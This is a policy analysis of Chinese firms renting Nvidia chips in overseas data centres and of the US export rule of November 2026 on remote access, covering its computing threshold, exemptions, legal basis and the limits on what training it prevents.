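The best documents concern Alibaba and Megaspeed, a neocloud based in Singapore. Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, totaling $13.3 billion. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) notes that the total combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, and that the records include about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. The total therefore does not measure how many chips Megaspeed bought.

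Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell's $3.6 billion deals* reports that the records list Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, with a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and an order of $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both changed an existing agreement for computing services. Reuters had earlier reported that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for capacity across Southeast Asia.

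These records are good evidence that an Alibaba company committed billions of dollars to computing abroad. They do not show who ultimately used the chips, that anyone in China logged in, or that any hardware went to China.

Megaspeed's public filings are consistent with a business that used its customers' money to grow. The Standard's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* reports that its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while its cash flow statement shows less than $1 million spent on investing activities in 2024. A company buying that much equipment for itself would normally report far more, so customers' deposits may have paid for it, or the bills may not have been due yet. CNN found Singapore records indicating that Alibaba had funded Megaspeed, according to Business Today's *Alibaba funding, Singapore base, $4 billion Nvidia chips*,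 but the amount is unknown.

Megaspeed has separately been accused of sending chips into China, which a rental business would not need to do. A *New York Times* investigation in October 2025 alleged that Megaspeed had either made its chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 and Singapore's police since 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's internal inquiry found no evidence of diversion, according to ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026). On 23 November 2026 Washington blacklisted both Megaspeed and Apex over possible diversion. Alibaba disputes the decision and says that Apex never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions.

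### ByteDance and state-linked users

The evidence on ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, comes mostly from analysts. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also attributed much of Malaysia's data center construction to ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Patel follows the industry closely but cited no contracts. Tan writes that ByteDance and Alibaba "seem to have primarily relied" on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models.

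Tan also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. The count doesn't show whether they got access or how much was involved, but it suggests that interest in renting extended beyond commercial companies.

### How much computing the known contracts provide

The INF, Tencent and Apex contracts are specific enough to roughly estimate the computing power involved. National Law Review puts a B200 chip at 36,000 TPP (total processing performance) and a 72-chip rack at 2,592,000 TPP, which gives about 83 million TPP for INF and 540 million for Tencent.

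The computing power of Apex's systems is harder to estimate. Both entries come to about $3.45 million per system. Indosat paid about $3.1 million per rack, so Apex's systems are probably similar racks, and 1,055 of them would have about 2.7 billion TPP. Using the cost of a whole site gives a lower estimate. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) estimates that an Indonesian data center with the computing power of 84,000 H100s cost $2.7 billion. At that rate, Apex's $3.64 billion would pay for the equivalent of about 113,000 H100s, or 1.8 billion TPP.

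| Customer and location | Hardware | Billion TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,304 Blackwell chips | 0.08 | 5,200 |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 0.54 | 34,000 |
| Alibaba's Apex, through Megaspeed | 1,055 systems | 1.8 to 2.7 | 113,000 to 173,000 |
| Total | | 2.4 to 3.4 | 152,000 to 212,000 |

Huawei's reported production of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026 comes to about 6.0 billion TPP. The three contracts provide roughly half that much computing power. That is more than the 1.3 to 1.5 billion TPP that Nvidia's licensed sales to China would provide in the quarter ending in October 2026 if all the chips sold were H200s.

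The total could be too high or too low. It is too high if the operators did not deliver everything or if the two Apex entries overlap, which they might, since both amended the same agreement. But it excludes ByteDance, Apex's deals with other operators, and anything that Chinese companies rent inside the United States, and it does not account for Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in memory speed.

The comparison also does not show that Chinese companies had more computing power abroad than at home. The chips in China include several years of domestic production, Nvidia chips bought before the controls or under license, and smuggled chips. Rented chips added a lot to that stock, and they probably made up a larger share of the chips available for training the biggest models than of the total.

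The contracts do not specify how much of the computing is for training and how much is for serving customers. Most of what is known about INF, Alibaba and ByteDance concerns training, which suits a distant data center because a delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters. But the same chips can also run the finished model, and ByteDance has many users outside China. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what their customers run, so the operators may not know the split either. The distinction mattered under the May 2025 statement, which covered only training, but the November 2026 rule counts the computing power a restricted company can use for any purpose.

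## How the US rule of November 2026 controls remote access

The main provision of the remote access rule, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license to supply advanced chips, or to change their use later, if the person responsible knows that restricted companies will get more than a certain amount of computing power from them. BIS is still regulating hardware, at least formally, and the rule does not require a license for renting out computing power as such.

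Suppose a Norwegian company is opening a data center near Oslo and orders 2,000 H100s, in 250 servers, from a manufacturer in Texas. A Norwegian bank has agreed to rent most of the chips, and the company is looking for other customers.

### The shipments covered

The delivery from Texas is an export. A delivery from a warehouse in Germany would be a reexport, and a sale by another Norwegian company would be an in-country transfer. Section 744.24 applies to all three, wherever the data center is. It covers the chips listed under 3A090, the servers listed under 4A090, products from other list entries that meet the same performance limits, and the related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold on its own.

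Buying foreign-made servers would not help the Norwegian company. A foreign product with only a small share of controlled American parts normally falls outside the EAR. But Morrison Foerster explains that a seller cannot rely on this allowance if it knows, at any point in the supply chain, that the chips inside will be put to a prohibited use.

### Whose access counts toward the threshold

The manufacturer needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the data center provides or will provide restricted companies with access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. If the operator can't or won't give enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the manufacturer has this knowledge, unless the manufacturer resolves the doubt before shipping.

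According to National Law Review, it takes 758 H100s, 334 B200s or five 72-chip Blackwell racks to exceed the threshold. The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy more than twice as much computing power every year without a license. But everything a customer bought would have counted toward that limit, while section 744.24 counts only the computing power that restricted companies can use. The Oslo data center's 2,000 chips have about 31.7 million TPP, and the manufacturer can ship them all without a license if every tenant is Norwegian and no one is working for a restricted company.

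Now suppose a game developer in Shenzhen wants to rent 500 of the chips:

500 × 15,832 = 7.9 million TPP

This is below the threshold. A retailer in Hangzhou then asks for another 300 chips, which would bring the two Chinese tenants' combined total to 12.7 million. Neither tenant exceeds the threshold alone, so the manufacturer has to know whether to add their totals together.

The threshold probably applies to all restricted companies at a data center combined. WilmerHale reads it that way, and the summary at the start of the rule refers to "companies" in the plural. The explanation that follows, however, describes access for "an entity" headquartered in one of the listed countries. If each tenant had its own allowance, the Oslo operator could rent 757 H100s to every Chinese company that asked, which would make the rule nearly pointless for a large data center. A combined total better fits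 the plural wording and the rule's purpose, and a careful exporter would use it.

Under either reading, BIS does not add up the chips one customer rents from unrelated operators. The Shenzhen developer could rent 500 chips in Oslo and another 500 from a competing operator in Stockholm without pushing either data center over the threshold.

### Linked data centers and intermediaries

The operator could not stay under the threshold by putting the Hangzhou retailer in a second data center it owns in Bergen if the Oslo and Bergen sites are "linked data centers". These are separate sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough. If the operator runs the two sites as a single pool, the Chinese tenants' 800 chips count together.

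Almost every data center is connected to others, so the rule's effect depends heavily on what makes two sites a unified whole. BIS could treat a cloud company's sites in several countries as one if the company lets customers move work freely between regions. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they offer restricted companies from the rest. It also names the counting method as one of the main issues for industry to raise with BIS.

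The threshold also counts computing power provided "for" a restricted company as well as "to" one, so a restricted company cannot avoid it by using an intermediary. If a Danish company instead rented the 300 chips to train a model for the Hangzhou retailer, that computing power would still count. According to BIS, as quoted by Holland & Knight, "for" covers a customer from an unrestricted country that is training models for a restricted company, taking part in the training, or "providing SI models to a D:5 company".

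The part about providing models could cover far more business than the other two. If the Danish company develops a model and sells it to customers in ten countries, a single buyer in Beijing might bring the company's chips into the count. The quoted wording does not distinguish between handing over a model's weights and selling its answers, which matters to any AI company with Chinese customers.

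### When tenants change after delivery

Suppose instead that the operator opens with only Norwegian tenants, so nobody needs a license. A year later the bank leaves, and the operator offers the developer in Shenzhen remote access to 800 of its chips. The chips stay in their racks, and the manufacturer in Texas has no part in the deal.

The operator now needs a license itself, because the rule treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even though the chips do not move. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the requirement applies to whoever possesses the chips, including someone who was not a party to the original shipment. An operator that bought its servers second-hand in Norway would also need a license for such a change.

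The operator could also exceed the threshold without taking on a new tenant. If it replaced the Shenzhen developer's 500 H100s with 500 B200s, at 36,000 TPP each, the developer's access would rise from 7.9 million to 18 million TPP.

When the manufacturer ships without a license, it has to tell the buyer that a later change to a restricted use requires BIS's approval, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). A Norwegian company, for example, might not otherwise expect to need American permission. BIS can also impose the license requirement on particular companies by sending them is-informed letters.

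### The exemption for recommendation systems

The license requirement does not apply to computing power provided only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses the next video in a social media feed or suggests products in an online shop. BIS says these functions do not pose the same threat to national security. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS.

The exemption covers only systems designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, and they must not generate new text, images, audio, video or software. The Hangzhou retailer can qualify if it uses its 300 chips to decide which shoes to show each visitor, but it would lose the exemption if the same system also wrote the product descriptions.

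The exemption's effect is less clear when a data center has several restricted tenants. Holland & Knight describes the exemption as covering the computing power used for recommendations, which suggests that the Oslo operator could leave the retailer's chips out of its total. WilmerHale describes it as applying when the data center provides computing power only for a recommendation system. On that reading, the retailer could lose its exemption because the Shenzhen developer uses the same data center.

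The exemption depends on what the tenant runs. BIS could have exempted certain chips instead, which would have been easier to check, but recommendation systems, such as those that rank videos, often use the same chips as language models.

### License decisions and the 90-day deadline

If the Oslo operator's plans require a license, no license exception will help. BIS reviews each application case by case.

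This makes the review of rentals more lenient than the review of some sales, although the rule leaves BIS free to approve most rentals or almost none. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), applications to send less powerful advanced chips to China get case-by-case review, while more powerful ones face a presumption of denial. The more powerful chips include Blackwell chips such as the B200. An application to sell a Chinese company 1,000 B200s for use in Shanghai would therefore face a presumption of denial, but an application to rent it the same chips in Oslo would not.

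Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect can continue under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days, by 19 December 2026. BIS requires data centers that already served restricted companies, and that provide a "significant" volume of computing power, to obtain a license if they want to continue. They must have the license, not just have applied for it, within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

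The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, but A&O Shearman considers it reasonable to assume that anything above 12 million TPP qualifies. On that assumption, both the INF Tech and Tencent contracts qualify, because INF's chips in Jakarta total about seven times the threshold and those that Tencent reportedly rented in Japan total 45 times. If Tencent's provider in Japan is supplying those chips as reported, it needs US permission to keep serving Tencent after mid-February.

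### Data centers inside the United States

Section 744.24 does not cover chips rented from a data center inside the United States. A manufacturer that delivers servers from Texas to Virginia has not exported them. Changing how the servers are used in Virginia is not an in-country transfer either, because the EAR define that term as a change within a foreign country. National Law Review adds that the section's notes refer to a "foreign data center" and BIS's explanation to data centers outside the United States.

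The Shenzhen developer could therefore rent 800 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a license under section 744.24. Older limits on helping with weapons work would still apply, and so would any sanctions on the developer. American intelligence agencies and police may find it easier to investigate a customer of a domestic data center, and the government could cut that customer off faster. But the developer would still get the computing power, so the rule limits where Chinese companies can rent chips more than whether they can rent them at all.

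The rule makes no exception for American companies abroad. An American cloud company with a data center in Oslo has to follow section 744.24 just as its Norwegian competitors do.

### Five more countries and the United Arab Emirates

Because of the risk of diversion, the rule's second new control requires companies to get a license to send advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the tenants are. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

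BIS reviews these applications case by case too. It considers American national security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work, and how closely it cooperates with BIS on enforcement, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A government in the region can therefore improve its companies' chances of approval by tightening its own controls. BIS also threatens to penalize countries that tolerate evasion.

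The exemption for recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent requires the exporter to report to BIS every month. Each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

Suppose the Oslo operator wants to build its next data center in Johor, Malaysia, beside one that belongs to an American cloud company. The Norwegian company needs a license for its first advanced chip, even if all its tenants are European, while the American company doesn't need one as long as its supplier files the reports. Either company needs a license if it provides restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP. BIS may find an American parent easier to question and punish, which would justify some difference in treatment. But the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over allied ones in some of the places where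 Chinese demand has driven construction.

In the United Arab Emirates, the terms of the license requirement come from a separate rule that BIS issued in July 2026 to give the country more favorable treatment. Companies outside the exception for preapproved entities still have to apply for a license, but their applications get a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman. Section 744.24 applies there as it does everywhere else abroad, so a preapproved data center in Abu Dhabi would still need a license to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company.

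### Whether BIS had the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the Commerce Department its current powers over dual-use exports. These powers cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and BIS had advised since 2009 that providing computing power is none of these. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule substantially narrows this position but does not abandon it. For example, a provider whose hardware is not on the list can still rely on the old advice.

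BIS has a reasonable argument for most of section 744.24. Export law has long restricted what buyers may do with controlled goods after delivery. The EAR already define an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, so a data center that stops serving a bank and starts training models for a Chinese company has arguably made such a transfer. BIS's case is stronger when the manufacturer knows about the Chinese tenant before shipping, because the shipment is plainly an export and BIS can set conditions on it.

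The 90-day deadline is harder to justify. Suppose the Oslo operator received its chips in 2025 and has rented 800 of them to the same Shenzhen company ever since. Nobody shipped the chips or changed their use on 19 November 2026, yet the rule requires the operator to get a license to continue. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition such a license would lift. The consequence BIS threatens also suggests that its authority over chips already delivered is uncertain. BIS warns of future export restrictions, which it clearly has the power to impose and which would stop the operator from getting new chips.

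In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS control remote access directly, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Because this power would not depend on a chip having left the United States, BIS might be able to use it for data centers in the United States as well as abroad.

The bill had not become law by early December. It will lapse unless both chambers pass the same text before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

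BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill. WilmerHale infers that officials thought they needed a new statute, which makes it awkward for BIS to claim the same authority without one. The inference is plausible but not conclusive, since an agency may support a bill to protect a power it believes it already has. If the bill lapses, that would not settle whether BIS already has the authority, because legislators can let a bill die for many reasons.

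The courts may not answer the question soon. The 2018 act exempts BIS's export control work from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal rules, so a company that wants to challenge this one may have to wait until BIS penalizes it, or argue that the agency went beyond its statute altogether. A large cloud provider that depends on new chips from Nvidia has little reason to do either.

Officials also disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The announcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of a split between agencies. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on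 Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The authorship does not affect the rule's legal force, but BIS staff will have to interpret the rule and decide the applications.

### The claim about earlier rentals

BIS also says that some rentals already needed a license before November 2026. It relies on section 744.23 of the EAR, the 2023 control on sending advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" that is a restricted company. BIS now says that this control "is not, and has never been" limited to chips that such a company receives. It reads "for an entity" as also covering chips sent on the company's behalf, because the company was either the real buyer or the main remote user, with more than 50% of the data center's computing power.

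The older control measures a share of the data center, while section 744.24 measures an amount of computing power. A rental can therefore fall under one and not the other:

| Rental to one Chinese company | Section 744.23, as BIS now reads it | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 of a data center's 1,000 H100s | 60%: covered | 9.5 million TPP: not covered |
| 3,000 of a data center's 10,000 H100s | 30%: not covered | 47.5 million TPP: covered |

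BIS's reading has some support in the wording, because "for" is broader than "to". It is most convincing when a Chinese company commits to a whole data center in advance and its deposit pays for the chips. That customer does almost everything a buyer does except take delivery, and a rule that ignored such arrangements would be easy to avoid.

Most of the evidence against BIS's reading comes from its own earlier guidance. Its advice on cloud computing suggested the opposite, and its May 2025 warning about training covered only models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. If a license was already necessary whenever a Chinese company rented most of a data center, it is odd that BIS did not say so then. The 50% figure is especially hard to present as a clarification, because nothing in the phrase "for an entity" implies a percentage.

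Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". Lawyers at Sheppard, writing in National Law Review, expressed disbelief that BIS was treating these rentals as violations going back to 2023. BIS had made a similar claim in May about chip purchases by foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

BIS tells companies to voluntarily disclose violations of the requirement. Disclosure usually reduces a penalty, but it also gives BIS evidence against the company and makes it harder for the company to argue later that the rental was legal. A company that stays silent is betting that BIS's interpretation will fail or that investigators won't find the contract.

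### Reactions up to early December

Nvidia told data center operators to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies, apparently anticipating BIS's 50% test. An operator that followed this instruction would probably pass BIS's test for older rentals, although a share of business is not quite the same as a share of computing power. The operator could still need a license under section 744.24. In a data center with 10,000 H100s, Chinese tenants could have well below half of the computing power and still have several times the 12 million TPP threshold.

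BIS announced the rule days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive of the Singapore neocloud Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. The Commerce and Justice departments said they had opened a criminal investigation into Megaspeed in 2025 and that Nvidia had put the company on a "no sell" list by June of that year, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Because the government's concerns about Megaspeed were well over a year old and lawyers had long expected a rule on remote access, the scandal may explain the rule's timing better than its content.

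Law firms that advise exporters and cloud companies raised objections within days. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and expects more companies to exceed it than would have exceeded the Diffusion Rule's limit. Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden for companies throughout the supply chain and advises them to prepare for enforcement inquiries. These firms sell compliance advice, so they have an interest in stressing a rule's difficulty, but several of their complaints concern gaps that BIS could fix with a sentence or two, such as the lack of a definition for "significant" volume.

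BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule already binds companies because it is an interim final rule. The February deadline for existing providers falls just 29 days after comments close, so many will have to apply for licenses before they know whether BIS will change the terms.

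## How much AI work fits under the computing threshold

Under the threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP, a foreign data center can give restricted companies the use of 757 H100s without a license. The number is smaller for newer chips. National Law Review puts Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, at 54,000 TPP, which gives

12,000,000 / 54,000 ≈ 222.2

so the 223rd B300 triggers the requirement.

Some known rentals are much larger than the threshold, including INF Tech's in Jakarta. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales 2026) describes a rental by ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary at a Norwegian data center run by the British company Nscale. At 36,000 TPP per chip, that rental totals at least six times the threshold.

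### Training time on 757 H100s

The time it takes to train a model depends on the total number of operations and on how fast the chips perform them:

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization)

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach, since they spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilization, which is good for a large run, 757 of them perform

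757 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second

or about 2.6 × 10^22 per day. The table compares this with estimates for well-known models that Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, collected.

| Total FLOP | Time on 757 H100s | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | 116 days | DeepSeek-V3 (2024): 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 2.1 years | GPT-4 (2023): 2.1 × 10^25 |
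| 6.6 × 10^25 | 7 years | GPT-5 (2025): 6.6 × 10^25 |
| 1 × 10^26 | 10.6 years | Size at which California's SB 53 starts to apply |

DeepSeek-V3 can be used to check the first row because its Chinese developer published the chip time. The full training took about 2.79 million hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same processing speed but slower links between chips. At that rate, 757 chips would take 153 days. The formula gives 128 days for V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the real run used about a fifth more chip time than the formula predicts, with a utilization of 33%.

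No company would spend seven years training a model that its competitors could train in a few months, so the threshold rules out a GPT-5-scale run at a single unlicensed site. It probably rules out current frontier runs by a wider margin, because developers have released several stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. However, they rarely publish how much computing power they used.

But the number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 on many tests with less than a sixth of the training computation. As methods improve, a company can do more with the same 757 chips.

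### Where TPP misjudges a chip

BIS calculates TPP at whichever bit length gives the highest result. The bit length makes no difference for the H100 or B200, but the B300 is 50% faster than the B200 at 4-bit operations and no faster at 16-bit ones, so BIS uses its 4-bit speed.

The largest clusters below the threshold would need the following times for 3 × 10^24 FLOP, at 40% utilization:

| Chips | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
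|---|---|---|---|
| 757 H100s | 116 days | 58 days | not supported |
| 333 B200s | 116 days | 58 days | 29 days |
| 222 B300s | 174 days | 87 days | 29 days |

A developer that trains with 16-bit numbers gets a third less computing power from B300s whose combined TPP equals the threshold than from H100s with the same total. A developer that could train entirely with 4-bit numbers could finish four times as fast as estimated for the H100s. The real gains are smaller because short numbers lose accuracy and some steps still need longer ones. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, yet its overall speed was only a third of the chips' 16-bit peak.

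TPP also doesn't measure memory speed, which matters most for running finished models. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368, just below the limits on the control list. According to *The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank IFP, the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at running models. Yet if H20s counted toward the threshold at all, each would count only 15% as much as an H100.

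### Renting from ten data centers

Because BIS does not add up rentals from unrelated operators, a company could rent 757 H100s from each of ten operators and have 7,570 chips. If the chips worked together as well as they would in one building, they could complete the 3 × 10^24 run in 12 days, the 2 × 10^25 run in 77 days and the 10^26 run in about 13 months.

The company could easily give each site a separate project. Training one model across all ten is harder, because chips normally exchange results after every step, and connections between distant sites are far slower than those inside a data center. Researchers have found ways to exchange less data. In one, called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then average their changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives figures for training a model with 5 billion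 parameters across two data centers, with each step taking one second. To keep the chips busy 90% of the time, the usual method needs a connection of 183 gigabits per second, while a compressed version of the new one needs 0.75.

According to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), the largest run over the ordinary internet trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight B200 chips. They trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were working about 94.5% of the time. In an earlier run, INTELLECT-1, which trained a model with 10 billion parameters, the figure was about 82%.

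The finished model did about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored higher than LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1% to 65.6%), and lower on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning (80.6% to 84.3%). Because the two models used different training data, the scores do not isolate any loss in performance from training over the internet.

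Waiting accounts for only part of the lost efficiency, since separate copies may also learn less from each operation. *Agora* (2026) reports a broader measure of efficiency for a model with 8.6 billion parameters, which volunteers trained over 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards. Their hardware processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster.

These runs were small by commercial standards. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Covenant-72B needed

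6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

which is a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's total and less than a hundredth of GPT-5's. With eight B200s each, the 20 participants had 5.8 million TPP between them. A restricted company could rent all of those chips at one data center without reaching the threshold, so Covenant-72B shows that the method works but not that it can deliver much more than the rule already allows.

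Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict limits on AI development, used a simulator to estimate what would happen at larger scales. He assumed each site had the computing power of only 16 H100s and a home-grade internet connection. Training efficiency fell from 80% with two sites to 37% with 34 and 15% with 625, mainly because averaging many diverging copies of the model wastes much of what they learned. Sites just below the BIS threshold could have 47 times as much computing power, so a developer would need far fewer of them and should lose less efficiency. Even if ten such sites wasted a third of their computing power, they could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in about four months, though nobody has demonstrated training at that scale over the internet.

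Large companies are already connecting distant data centers because one site cannot supply enough power and cooling for 100,000 chips or more (Shilov 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*). If they use these sites as one pool, BIS would count them as linked. A customer that coordinates ten separate rentals with its own software may also be linking them, but each operator and its supplier would see only one small contract and might lack the knowledge that triggers the license requirement.

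Splitting up rentals is a much less practical way to replace all the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the rented clusters suitable for frontier training have the power of about 1.2 million H100s, though it calls its numbers illustrative. Matching that with rentals below the threshold would take about 1,600 unlinked data centers.

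### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and running copies

A company that starts with an open-weight model can skip the most expensive part of training, although these models trail the best closed ones. It can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned Covenant-72B on 14.8 billion tokens to turn it into a chatbot. That took about 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which 757 H100s could do in about six hours. A threshold anywhere near 12 million TPP could not prevent this kind of fine-tuning.

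In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts can take most of the computing power. Separate sites can do this work with little communication, as long as they periodically receive updated weights. Rahman considers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning easier to spread over several sites than initial training. The threshold still limits how many attempts each site can generate, which matters for a developer that needs billions of them.

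Running a finished model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, or about 74 billion operations per token. Utilization is usually lower than in training because the chips spend more time waiting for memory. At 10%, 757 H100s would produce

(757 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.1) / (74 × 10^9) ≈ 1 million tokens per second

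That is enough to run about 20,000 copies of a model in parallel at 50 tokens per second each. A larger model or longer documents would reduce the number considerably.

ChinaTalk says the threshold is low enough to catch large deployments, and it would constrain a company that serves many millions of users. But 20,000 copies of a model running below the threshold could search for flaws in a lot of software at once, and a group that wanted help with a weapon would need only one copy. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to deny computing power at a level suited to "training or running" advanced models, but the threshold is much better at limiting training than running.

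### The Diffusion Rule's allowance

The threshold is 45% of the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import each year under its exception for small orders. Customers could accumulate chips under the exception, so three years of purchases could have reached about 80 million TPP, or 5,100 H100s. According to the legal news site JD Supra, suppliers also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, which is about 200 H100s.

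WilmerHale considers the new threshold low compared with the older allowance, but restricted companies could not use that allowance. A government can reasonably let a Brazilian university buy more chips without a license than it lets a Chinese company rent.

### Whether the limit should be lower or higher

Supporters of a lower limit can point out that the current one allows a developer to complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in four or five months, fine-tune a model in hours or run thousands of copies of a capable model. A lower limit would also make it harder to combine small rentals into a large training run. The strictest proposal Rahman discusses, part of an international agreement to restrict AI training, would require developers to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about 253,000 TPP). A developer with 16 H100s would need about 15 years for the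 3 × 10^24 run, but could still repeat Covenant-72B's fine-tuning in 12 days. Rahman also recommends limits on a cluster's total memory, which determines how large a model it can hold.

The argument for a higher limit is that most customers with 800 H100s are not training anything near the frontier. ChinaTalk calls the threshold a "very small cluster" and considers only clusters of more than 2,000 chips suitable for frontier training. The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), made a similar complaint in its comments to BIS on the Diffusion Rule, calling the rule "poorly calibrated" and rejecting the government's claim that it would leave most AI technology alone. SIA's members sell chips, so they benefit from higher limits, but a limit that covers ordinary business does take up officials' time.

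A limit of 2,000 H100s, however, would let a single site complete the 3 × 10^24 run in 44 days and a run the size of GPT-4's in about ten months. It might also save less work than its supporters expect. BIS expects only about a hundred more license applications a year, according to ChinaTalk. Much of the work is identifying a data center's customers and their owners, which suppliers would still have to do under a higher limit.

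A fixed threshold becomes harder to defend as the industry grows. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continues for two more years, 12 million TPP will fall to about one-eleventh of its current share of the world's computing power, and BIS would have to raise the threshold to about 130 million to keep the share constant. Raising it would make sense if the aim is to preserve an American lead, which depends on how much computing power each side has, but not if the aim is to keep certain abilities from dangerous people, because better training methods will let them do more harm with the same chips.

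Halving the threshold would halve what a company can rent from each operator, but the company could then rent from twice as many. Limiting each customer's total rentals across operators would address this more directly, but BIS would need information that no single operator or chip supplier has, because they can't see their competitors' contracts.

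## Checking customers, workloads and the location of chips

A limit on rented computing power works only if someone can identify who is using the chips. Some rules also depend on what the customer is doing with the chips, and controls on smuggling depend on where the chips are. Data center operators have most of this information, so governments rely on them and their suppliers to do much of the checking.

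### Finding out who the customer is

The American rule on remote access depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. To find the ultimate parent, an operator traces ownership from the company that signs the contract up to an owner that nobody else controls. A company's place of registration is a poor guide to where its headquarters are. Alibaba and Tencent are both registered in the Cayman Islands but have their headquarters in Hangzhou and Shenzhen. Some jurisdictions do not publish shareholders' names, so the operator may have to rely on documents from the customer.

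BIS expects a chip supplier to obtain the data center's customer checks and be able to hand them over. The checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". The wording that National Law Review quotes sets no minimum ownership share. Inspur owns a third of the parent of Aivres, which supplied the chips INF Tech rents in Jakarta. If a data center customer had a similar owner, the operator would probably have to record the stake, although a one-third owner is not normally an ultimate parent.

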